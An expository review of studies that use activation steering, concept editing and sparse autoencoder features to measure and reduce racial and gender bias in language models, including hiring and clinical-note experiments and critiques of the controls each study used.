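A random direction is an easier control to beat than it sounds, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is almost at right angles to any direction a researcher might care about. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this for a vector meant to make the model Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with the user's beliefs. The cosines between this vector and 320 random directions had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Vectors of equal length can change a model's predictions by different amounts, so they also scaled every direction until it changed predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.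 None of the 320 random directions had as large an average effect on the behaviour as the real vector.

Their harder control keeps the original pairs of examples but randomly swaps the two labels within each pair before averaging. Four of 320 such directions had a larger effect than the real vector. This isn't clear evidence against the vector, because all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Swapping labels often leaves much of a direction intact. In the invented example with three résumés, the differences between the woman's and the man's version were (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 5). Swapping the labels in only the third pair gives an average difference of (1, 0.67), which still has a cosine of 0.94 with the original gender direction.

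Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested nine doses on four open models and seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal (none of them about demographic groups). Raj also reports each dose relative to the activations it changes:

relative strength = length of the added vector ÷ average length of an activation at that layer

A vector of length 5 is a dose of 0.05 when added to activations with an average length of 100. The same vector would be a dose of 0.5 at a layer where the average length is 10.

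Testing on new prompts matters because a direction may capture the format of the examples instead of their meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random directions of equal length. The vectors beat the random directions by 4.94 on a standardised scale with the original coding of the answers, but their average advantage was zero when the coding was reversed. So a vector can easily beat random directions even though much of its effect depends on how the answers are coded.

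Raj sets a limit in advance on how much an edit may damage the model's other abilities. Accuracy on each of three general tests may fall by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. For example, an estimated loss of 0.5 points with an interval that reaches 1.8 would fail the 1-point limit but pass the 3-point limit. On new questions, 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. Settings that passed could still harm abilities that the three tests don't measure.

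Four studies have edited activations to reduce demographic bias. One is by Karvonen and Marks, whose résumé prompts brought out gaps that simpler tests had missed. The others are Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, and Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*. Going by the main text of each paper, they ran these checks:

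| Study | Random control | Several doses | New prompts | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | No | No | Yes | General knowledge, acceptance rates |
| Nguyen and Tan | Yes | No | Yes, mostly without success | Acceptance rates |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No, but several layers | For fine-tuning | Unanswered questions, for fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | General knowledge, science, fluency |

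### Realistic résumé prompts

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés for IT jobs and gave each one names and pronouns that suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and they did in simple prompts, where the race gap in interview rates stayed at about 2 percentage points or less in all four open models.

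Adding text from Meta's careers page widened the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women. Both patterns held in every model that developed a gap. The researchers deleted Meta's language about people from varied backgrounds, a possible cause, but commercial models still showed gaps of similar size.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. With the Meta text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, and adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. An employer would therefore learn little about bias under one version of the prompt by testing another.

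Reading the models' reasoning did not help detect the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the name and pronouns, and found that the reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. One candidate got an interview as Tamika Williams because of 20 years of experience and transferable skills. As Todd Baker, the same candidate was rejected for relying too much on government and military experience and for an outdated résumé format. The reasoning for Williams had noted both weaknesses but dismissed them. The gap in interview rates is better evidence that the name and pronouns mattered than any single changed decision, because a borderline résumé might get a different answer on a second run.

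Deleting names from résumés would not be enough to prevent this. Karvonen and Marks also added one line to anonymous résumés, stating that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The researchers had matched the colleges roughly by region and academic standing, though a college can still suggest things other than race.

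### Affine concept editing

To test whether race and gender directions were behind these gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations. The directions came from a separate set of short decision scenarios, written by a language model and covering areas such as hiring and credit. For gender, the method works as follows at each layer:

1. Average the activations for the two groups over all tokens. The averages are r(women) and r(men).
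2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by its standard deviation σ. (A constant of 0.0001 prevents division by zero.) Rescale the result to length 1:

   d = (r(women) − r(men)) ÷ (σ + 0.0001), and u = d ÷ length of d

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups' projections:

   b = ½ × (r(women)·u + r(men)·u)

4. Move every new activation h to that midpoint:

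   h(new) = h − (h·u − b)u

The method does the same for race and subtracts both corrections together, at every token and every layer.

In the invented example from earlier, u was (0.6, 0.8) without the division by σ, and the two groups had average projections of 9.2 and 4.2, so the midpoint is b = 6.7. The activation (4, 7) has a projection of 8.0, so the edit subtracts 1.3u and gives (3.22, 5.96). Ablation subtracted 8.0u. In practice, ablation's larger change left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while affine editing did not.

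Dividing by σ, called *whitening*, gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot in general. It reduced the damage to the Gemma 3 models, but it also leaves part of the difference between the groups' averages in place. This is because the edit moves activations only along u, and after whitening, u no longer points straight from one group's average to the other's. Suppose the standard deviations in the example were 1 and 2. The difference (3, 4) becomes (3, 2), so u becomes (0.83, 0.55). After the edit, the groups' averages still differ by (−0.92, 1.38), a distance of 1.7 compared with 5 before. A probe could detect this remaining difference, so the method can stop a model from using gender in a decision while the model still encodes it.

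The edit reduced most gaps to under 1 point and all of them to under 2.5 points. It also removed most of the college gap, even though the directions came from other texts and the résumés contained no names. This is good evidence that the race direction captures more than first names.

To check for damage, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the average acceptance rate. All figures are percentages, before and after the edit:

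| Model | MMLU | Accepted, simple prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. If the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, and the edit raised every group to the rate of the most favoured one, the overall rate would rise by 12 points. It rose by 13.5, so the edit must have made this model more lenient in general. Its MMLU score also fell more than any other model's.

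Gemma 2 27B provides the clearest evidence, because its gap closed while its acceptance rate and MMLU score hardly changed. A control edit along a random direction would still be useful, provided it moved the activations as far as the real edit did. Researchers could also easily add a dose test by moving the activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the midpoint and checking whether the gap shrinks in proportion.

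### Distributed alignment search

Nguyen and Tan studied race in two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented applicants to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. They gave each applicant a name that suggests a race and a few facts, such as a grade average and the number of recommendation letters. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names, the reverse of the pattern that Karvonen and Marks found in larger models.

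The bias score compares a model's decisions on the same qualifications under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. Each acceptance counts as 1 and each rejection as 0, and the score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions. Telling it that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.1, and adding a sentence rejecting affirmative action made it reject every applicant.

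A difference in means depends only on the inputs, because researchers decide which texts belong to which group. *Distributed alignment search* also uses the model's decisions. It looks for the part of an activation that changes a decision in the same way as a new name would:

1. Take a target profile, such as Scott with good grades, and a source profile, such as Deandre with poor grades. Ask the model about Scott's qualifications under the name Deandre. This is the answer that the edit should reproduce.
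2. Choose a candidate subspace R, which is a set of directions. Run the model on Scott's original profile, but replace the part of the activation inside R with the same part of Deandre's:

   h(new) = part of h(target) outside R + part of h(source) inside R

3. Compare the model's answer with the one from step 1, adjust R to reduce the error, and repeat with about 2,000 pairs of profiles.

Suppose R is the line along u = (0.6, 0.8), the target activation is (4, 7) and the source activation is (2, 3). Their projections onto u are 8.0 and 3.6. The swap subtracts the difference, 4.4u, from the target and gives (1.36, 3.48), which has the source's projection onto u and the target's component perpendicular to u.

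For Gemma, R had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. On new pairs of profiles, swapping R at the last token produced the right answer in up to 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Swapping only R worked better than swapping the whole activation, which also copies the source profile's qualifications. On Llama, the best result was about 72%.

This is direct evidence that the model uses R, but weaker evidence that R represents race. The search scores a subspace only on whether the decisions match, so a subspace that recorded how much each name helps an applicant, with no information about race as such, would score equally well.

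Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove the bias by replacing the part of each activation inside R with its average over all races, or by deleting it. For Gemma's admissions decisions, the results were:

| Edit | Bias score | Asian admitted | Black admitted | Latino admitted | White admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Average the race part | 5.8 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
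| Delete the race part | 2.6 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Average the whole activation | 11.9 | 56.5% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 61.3% |
| Delete 500 random dimensions | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row has a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone. That row is a fair control for deletion but not for averaging, where the equivalent control would average 500 random dimensions.

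In Gemma, averaging the race part cut the bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Deleting that part worked better for admissions, but made Gemma reject every applicant in hiring. In Llama, averaging reduced the admissions score by about a third but reversed which groups the model favoured. Llama's hiring score rose from 26.8 to 37.8, as acceptance of Asian applicants fell from 83% to about 20% and acceptance of White applicants rose from 50% to 84.5%.

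Averaging the whole activation also removes any difference between races at that token and layer, but most of Gemma's admissions bias remained. Later layers must get information about race from somewhere else, probably the tokens of the name. Karvonen and Marks avoid this problem by editing every token at every layer. It is unclear why averaging only part of the activation works better than averaging all of it.

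### Why one race direction transfers and another does not

Nguyen and Tan found their race subspace in prompts that describe an admissions candidate in a paragraph. They then tried it in three other settings:

- **Hiring instead of admissions.** Averaging reduced the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised acceptance by 4 points. They count this as a success, but deleting 500 random dimensions did almost as well, with a score of 4.0 and a rise of 6 points.
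- **A bulleted list instead of a paragraph.** The score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, mainly because acceptance dropped from 41% to 4%.
- **Race stated outright instead of suggested by a name.** The score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole activation brought it down to 5.1.

A subspace from bulleted lists did reduce bias in paragraphs, from 10.9 to 6.4, with little change in acceptance. On Llama, no subspace worked properly in a new setting.

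Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred much better, from short synthetic scenarios to real résumés. This is most likely because their training text came from 116 different scenarios, while Nguyen and Tan fitted 500 dimensions to profiles that all followed one template, so those dimensions could easily have fitted the template itself. But Karvonen and Marks also used larger models and edited more layers, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

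### Steering only when a detector finds bias

FairSteer, a method by Li and colleagues, edits a model's activations only when a linear probe predicts that the model is about to give a stereotyped answer. The probe reads the last token's activation at one middle layer. The edit adds a vector that pushes the model toward a neutral answer. This vector is the difference in mean activations computed from 110 BBQ questions, each paired once with the stereotyped answer and once with "not enough information".

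On BBQ, the detector helped raise the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 71.0% to 90.2%, whereas adding the vector every time lowered it to 62.2%. This is likely because the vector mostly pushes the model to choose the "unknown" option, which is wrong whenever the context gives the answer. On CrowS-Pairs, which has no such option and compares the probabilities of two sentences, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell only from 67.8% to 66.8%.

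MMLU scores fell by at most 0.4 points in six models. This is only limited reassurance, because the detector's training data included MMLU questions and it could have learned to ignore them. Scores on two science tests outside that training data also barely changed.

Like the probes of Pearman and colleagues, this probe only predicts an answer that the model is about to give, so "bias detector" is too strong a name for it.

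### Adding race instead of removing it

Sun and colleagues reached the opposite recommendation. They compared versions of Llama 3 before and after *alignment*, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Their implicit test is a two-word version of the word test by Bai and colleagues, with "black" and "white" as the labels for words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Their explicit test asks whether the model agrees that "black" is more related to "revolver". On the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment had opposite effects on the two:

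| Test | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the negative link | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white" in the implicit test, the aligned model chose the pairing that was negative for Black people only 38.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random pairing. With the original words and an instruction to treat them purely as colours, it chose the negative pairing for "black" 93.6% of the time, nearly the same as without that instruction. The model therefore seemed to be reading "black" as a colour in the original test.

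To check this internally, Sun and colleagues took the activation for "black" or "white" from the word test in the 8-billion-parameter model. They inserted it in place of a blank in another prompt, which asks whether the blank refers to race or colour. They then calculated

race-blind score = rise in the probability of "color" − rise in the probability of "race"

The aligned model scored 0.188 in the ordinary word test, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours, and −0.345 with names. The model before alignment scored −0.022 in the ordinary word test, so it gave the two meanings nearly equal weight.

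If failing to recognise race causes the negative pairings, adding information about race should reduce them. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of the two words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and used them to replace the original activations in the word test, ten layers at a time. Negative pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average. Replacements in early layers worked best, and those that started after layer 18 had little or no effect. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races, and negative pairings fell to 42.4%.

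In the paper's results, injecting activations achieved a reduction of about 26 percentage points, and fine-tuning achieved a reduction of 54.9 percentage points (97.3 − 42.4). The paper's introduction instead attributes the 54.9 figure to injecting activations and gives it as a percentage.

Neither experiment includes the control it needs most, a test of whether the effect is specific to race. Random pairing gives 50%, so any edit that scrambles the meaning of "black" and "white" would also move the result from 97% toward 50%. The obvious control is to inject activations from "Color: black and white". If negative pairings stayed near 97%, that would show race made the difference. The weak effect in later layers doesn't show whether race or scrambling was responsible, because attention may already have carried the meaning of the two words to other tokens by then.

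The fine-tuning result has more support. Fine-tuning just the early layers also reduced biased answers to BBQ questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%, while the share of responses that gave no answer rose only from 0.7% to 3.7%. Fine-tuning the late layers raised that share to 17.4%.

### Do the results conflict?

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by removing race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding race, but they measured different things. The hiring study measured a gap in decisions about people whose race is fairly clear from their names, so its measure of bias concerns how the model uses race. The word test measured at most an association, perhaps with a colour instead of a racial group. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, regardless of what the model's activations represent.

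Adding race made the word pairings less negative toward "black", and removing race made hiring decisions less favourable to Black candidates. Both results would make sense if recognising race shifts an aligned model's answers in favour of Black people. In the word test, that shift would counteract a negative association. In hiring, the résumés are identical, so there would be less to counteract and the shift would appear as a gap in favour of Black candidates.

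Some independent evidence supports this explanation. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of résumés that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status. Aligned models chose Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and women 13% more often than men. In ten before-and-after comparisons, alignment increased both advantages roughly fivefold.

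Wang and colleagues also looked inside the open model Olmo-3-32B. They changed one candidate's stated race and measured how far the activation moved along the direction that separates the two possible answers. They only projected the activation onto this direction and did not edit it. The increase due to alignment was near zero in early layers and largest at the end. The projection at the last layer is almost the same as the model's output, so the gradual increase through the deeper layers is more informative.

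The aligned model Gemma 2B doesn't fit this explanation, since it favoured White applicants in Nguyen and Tan's tests. Researchers could test the explanation by applying affine editing for race while an aligned model does the word test with names like DeShawn and Jake. If the explanation is right, negative pairings for Black names should rise from 38.5% toward 50% or beyond. The edit that makes hiring decisions fairer would then make the model's word associations more negative toward Black people.

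## Sparse autoencoder features linked to bias

A single race direction contains everything that differs on average between texts about two groups. It includes both the fact that DeShawn is usually a Black man's name and any stereotypes the model has learned about Black men, so removing the direction weakens both. Sparse autoencoders, which BiasLens uses to build its concept vectors, split an activation into many smaller parts. Researchers hope this will separate the fact from the stereotypes.

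### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished language model. Its dictionary usually has tens of thousands of *features*, each with its own direction d. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the two equations. The encoder works out how strongly each feature f is present in the activation h:

a(h) = σ(W·h + b)

W and b are learned, and σ turns small and negative values into zero. The decoder then adds the features back together to get an approximate copy of the activation, where c is a constant vector:

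ĥ = Σ a_f(h) × d_f + c

Training balances two aims, which *SteerRM* (2026) writes as a single loss:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × Σ a_f(h)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. With a suitable λ, typically no more than a few hundred features are active for any one token.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and c is zero. The dictionary has a feature for women's names with direction (0.6, 0.8) and one for care work with direction (1, 0). The activation (4, 4) is then 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0). Setting the care-work feature to zero leaves (3, 4), with the women's-name feature still at 5. Ablating the whole direction (1, 0), as in the previous section, would leave (0, 4), removing part of the name information too.

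A sparse autoencoder might separate a stereotype from the knowledge of who belongs to a group. Women's names and mentions of care work, for example, each often appear without the other, so two features describe the text more efficiently than one. But the loss has no term for gender or race, so one feature may cover both a name and a stereotype if they nearly always occur together in the training text, and a weak stereotype may get no feature at all.

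*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) found that ablating single neurons barely reduced stereotypes, and proposes using sparse autoencoders instead.

### Five tasks and two ways to choose features

Shan and Mueller tested this idea most directly. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each word, much like the word test of Bai and colleagues. Two of the five tasks involve recognition, matching names to a gender or race, and two involve stereotyping, matching professions to a gender or race. The fifth task, matching professions to a level of education, falls between recognition and stereotyping because some professions do require a degree. The names came from eight groups of 50, one for each combination of four races and two genders, and there were 41 professions.

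Shan and Mueller then had to decide which features to remove, and compared two methods. *Attribution* ranks a feature by its effect on the model's answer:

effect = log P(label, with the feature) − log P(label, with the feature set to zero)

If removing a feature lowers the probability of "Female" from 0.8 to 0.4, its effect is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the effect was estimated with *integrated gradients*. This method raises the feature from zero to its actual strength in steps, measures how steeply the output changes at each step, and multiplies the average slope by the strength. A feature with a strength of 2 and slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would have an estimated effect of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

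*Correlation* ranks a feature by how closely its strength tracks a demographic label, for example whether the model labelled the word "Asian". A feature that ranks high may still have no influence on the answer. Correlation therefore shows roughly what the model encodes, while attribution estimates what it uses to produce the answer. Confirming that estimate requires removing the feature and checking the effect.

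For each method, Shan and Mueller took the top 100 features at every layer and set them to zero at the last token of each name or profession. They also tried zeroing the features that appeared in both lists, and those that appeared only in the attribution list.

Their measure of bias is the *KL divergence* between the model's answers P and a reference distribution R:

KL = Σ P(c) × log₂(P(c) ÷ R(c))

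The sum runs over the possible labels c. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, but its values fit base 2. For gender and race, R is an even split. If the model labels "nurse" female in six of eight answers, KL = 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5) = 0.19. Eight out of eight would give 1, the maximum for two labels. For education, R is the actual distribution of education levels in each profession, from US labour statistics.

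### Effects on gender, race and education

These are the main results, averaged over professions. "Source" is the task that Shan and Mueller used to choose the features.

| Type of bias | Features removed | Source | Name accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Attribution | Names | 87.3% → 88.0% | 0.686 → 0.644 |
| Race | Attribution | Names | 94.9% → 92.9% | 0.910 → 0.599 |
| Race | Attribution | Professions | 94.9% → 94.3% | 0.910 → 0.700 |
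| Race | Correlation | Names | 94.9% → 95.2% | 0.910 → 1.125 |
| Race | Correlation | Professions | 94.9% → 81.1% | 0.910 → 1.011 |
| Race | In both lists | Names | 94.9% → 95.1% | 0.910 → 1.784 |
| Education | Attribution | Professions | – | 1.692 → 2.969 |
| Education | Correlation | Professions | – | 1.692 → 1.172 |

In relative terms, the best gender edit cut bias by 6.1% and raised name recognition by 0.8%. The best race edit cut bias by 34.2% and lowered recognition by 2.1%. For education, removing attribution features raised bias by 75.5%, while removing correlation features lowered it by 30.7%.

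The 6.1% reduction for gender seems to come from only about three changed answers. Each of the 41 professions appears eight times, giving 328 answers in all, and the average fall of 0.042 per profession adds up to 1.72. Shan and Mueller report falls of 0.54 for "CEO", 0.54 for "supervisor" and 0.59 for "cook", which total 1.67, and hardly any change elsewhere. A profession's score falls by 0.54 when one of eight identical answers changes, or by 0.59 if only seven of the answers are valid.

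The race result is much firmer, since the same arithmetic implies at least 20 or so changed answers. Bias fell sharply for "sheriff" (by 1.45), "engineer" (by 1.27) and "cashier" (by 1.09), but rose for "janitor" (by 0.36) and "carpenter" (by 0.26). An edit that made the model answer at random would also lower this KL, because the reference is an even split. The other rows for race make that explanation less likely, since removing different features raised bias, in one case nearly doubling it. Removing 100 random active features per layer would be a better control.

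For education, removing attribution features made the model default to one popular answer, an effect Shan and Mueller call *prior collapse*. The answers for "teacher" went from 75% bachelor's and 25% master's degrees to 100% bachelor's. For "counselor", the share of master's degrees fell from 75% to zero.

Removing correlation features made the model's answers more varied, which is not always an improvement. Before the edit, the model gave lawyers a doctoral-level degree every time. Afterwards it did so 43% of the time and gave them a bachelor's degree 29% of the time, although lawyers in the United States normally need a law degree. The average distance from the labour statistics fell, but I hesitate to call this change a reduction in bias.

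### Are stereotypes independent of recognition?

Shan and Mueller conclude that demographic bias and demographic recognition are "mechanistically independent", but in the same paper they describe race bias as "deeply entangled" with the mechanisms that recognise race. Both claims can't be right for race without some qualification.

The table gives evidence that race bias and name recognition depend on separate mechanisms. Ablating attribution features reduced race bias by a third and hardly changed name recognition. Ablating correlation features from the profession task lowered recognition to 81.1% but did not reduce bias. If a single mechanism produced both, damaging it should have reduced both.

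But race bias fell most after removing features from the *name* task, which attribution had selected because they seemed to matter for recognising a name's race. Removing the features from the stereotyping task itself reduced bias less. The two tasks therefore share features. The model may still have recognised a name's race after the removal only because it has other ways to do so, which would not show that the two tasks use separate mechanisms.

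The effect also depends on the prompt format. When the prompt asked for the label before the word (e.g. "Asian" before "engineer"), every race edit increased race bias and lowered name accuracy. Gender bias still fell in that format, but name accuracy also dropped somewhat. A general mechanism for racial stereotypes should not depend on the order of the label and the word.

The features themselves suggest an explanation. The ones with the highest attribution respond to dates, numbers, programming syntax and technical terms, and Shan and Mueller think the model treats formal language as a sign of competence, which it then links to demographic groups. It seems simpler to suppose that these features help the model follow the prompt, which demands exactly eight lines with a hyphen in each. Removing attribution features also made the output messier, with an average rise of 30% in *perplexity*,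 a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text. (For the best race edit the rise was only 3.4%, so messy output can't be the whole story there.)

Winogender gives better evidence about gender bias. It is a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the occupation's usual gender. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. The reported figures imply that accuracy on the gendered sentences that fit the stereotype fell only slightly, from about 87% to 85%, so the model was relying less on the stereotype and had not just become better at resolving pronouns.

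This effect is far larger than three changed answers, and it occurred in ordinary sentences. But all four ways of choosing features worked about equally well, with accuracies of 78.3% to 79.6% on the conflicting sentences, even though two of them had slightly increased gender bias in the profession task. If the choice of features matters so little, a random set might work too. Without that control, the results don't show that these features encode the stereotype.

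In one model and one prompt format, removing certain features changed racial stereotyping a good deal but name recognition very little. This result is too narrow to show that the two are independent. Shan and Mueller could not repeat the edits on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use.

### What a feature's label predicts

People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. An early experiment at Anthropic showed that these names are an unreliable guide to what the features control, so an auditor can't assume that a feature called "gender bias" controls gender bias.

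Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose them from a dictionary of 34 million, mostly for their connection to social bias or politics, and added each feature's direction to the activations at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge scores stayed fairly steady for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but scores fell sharply outside that range.

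The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of steering a "gender bias awareness" feature while the model completes a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the completions used both "he" and "she". At a steering strength of 5, the model wrote "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it ignored the prompt and wrote about men in elementary teaching.

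Turning this feature up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature does not particularly respond to texts about age. An auditor who measured only gender bias would have missed the larger effect. Anthropic's explanation is that a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, and its effect on the output may not match that label.

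Two features reduced bias across all nine BBQ categories. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The other feature, "neutrality and impartiality", lowered accuracy slightly. It may have reduced bias partly by pushing the model toward answering "unknown", as the vector in FairSteer did.

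These results are more than two years old, and the researchers estimated each answer from only ten samples, so small differences may be noise. They also did not compare these features with random ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 returns to the question of labels and reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behaviour.

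A much larger test by Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, supports the same conclusion. They removed features one at a time from three open models, including Gemma-2-9B, and covered six categories, including age and gender but not race. To find candidate features, they gave each model an ambiguous BBQ-style question followed by either the stereotyped answer or the alternative, and selected the features whose strength differed most between the two.

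One question asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The two answers differ in age as well as in whether they fit the stereotype, so contrasting them can easily select features that only encode age. The results are consistent with this. Of the 139 features with a published label, 123 had one that matched the category. These labels were about seniority or childhood for age, and about pronouns or family roles for gender.

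Removing the features had mixed effects on a separate set of stereotypes. On Gemma-2-9B, 58.1% of the changes reduced bias, but only 3.1% of all changes were statistically significant reductions. If the test was two-sided at the usual 5% level, about 2.5% would be expected by chance. The best autoencoder, on Llama 3.1 8B, produced significant reductions in 9.6% of cases. Removing disability features with that autoencoder made Llama's answers more stereotyped, whereas removing them from Gemma made its answers less stereotyped.

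No feature had a similar effect across all six categories. This result is less informative because the criterion compares the variation between categories with the average effect, so any feature with a small, noisy effect would fail it. The experiment may also understate the combined effect of features, since removing one leaves any others that carry the same stereotype in place. Shan and Mueller, by contrast, removed 100 features at every layer.

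### Race in clinical notes

Hospital notes are a harder test, since they are long and race can be relevant to some medical questions. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used discharge summaries from patients who had reported their race as Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. Ahsan and Wallace took the highest activation of each feature from Gemma 2 2B and 9B in each note and trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these values.

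In both models, the most predictive feature was one for references to African Americans. On its own, it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Ahsan and Wallace found that it activated on explicit words such as "Black" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also activated on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

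Sparse autoencoders are good at this kind of discovery because nobody has to suggest concepts such as cocaine or prison in advance. A probe for race would have returned only a score. But here too, the feature labels needed checking against clinical text. One feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacement.

To see whether the race feature affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace increased its strength while the model read a summary of a hospital stay, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points. Those runs also replaced the activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, so copying errors alone can't explain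 the rise with the race feature.

The model's explanations never gave race as a reason. In one case, the smaller model changed its answer to "yes" and cited the patient's stress and anxiety.

Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so the effects of 51 and 80 points are closer to a maximum than to the effect a patient's race would normally have. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so turning it up may have added information about violence as well as race. The experiment shows that the model links race and violence in one feature, but not how much a note that simply says "African-American" would change the prediction.

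They next tried to reduce bias by removing the feature. In the simpler test, the model invented a patient with a given condition. This is the share of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

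Removing one feature worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. The results were very different when the model had to judge real notes or detailed medical scenarios. Here Ahsan and Wallace wrote the patient's race into otherwise identical texts and measured

gap = (logit of "yes" − logit of "no") for Black patients − the same difference for White patients

A *logit* is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The largest gap was 0.51, for whether the notes suggested a risk of uterine fibroids. This means the odds of "yes" against "no" were e^0.51 ≈ 1.67 times as high when the notes said the patient was Black. Fibroids are more common among Black women, but the task was to judge the evidence in one patient's notes.

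This time they removed all the features related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, after checking the list by hand. (Samuel Marks and colleagues had removed gender features in a similar way from a classifier trained on skewed data.) The fibroids gap shrank by only 0.05, leaving the odds still 1.58 times as high. The gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy shrank by 0.03, and removing the features had no effect in the other three tests. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of five tests, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for White patients.

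Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's representation of race is more spread out in complex tasks and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing more features would also remove medical knowledge that the model needs. The autoencoders may also be part of the problem, since they were trained on the base model's activations rather than those of the chat version studied. Editing five layers at once did not help.

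Karvonen and Marks got much better results by editing whole race and gender directions at every layer and token. A coarse direction may capture information that a short list of features misses. But they studied hiring in larger models, and a fair comparison would apply both edits to the same notes.

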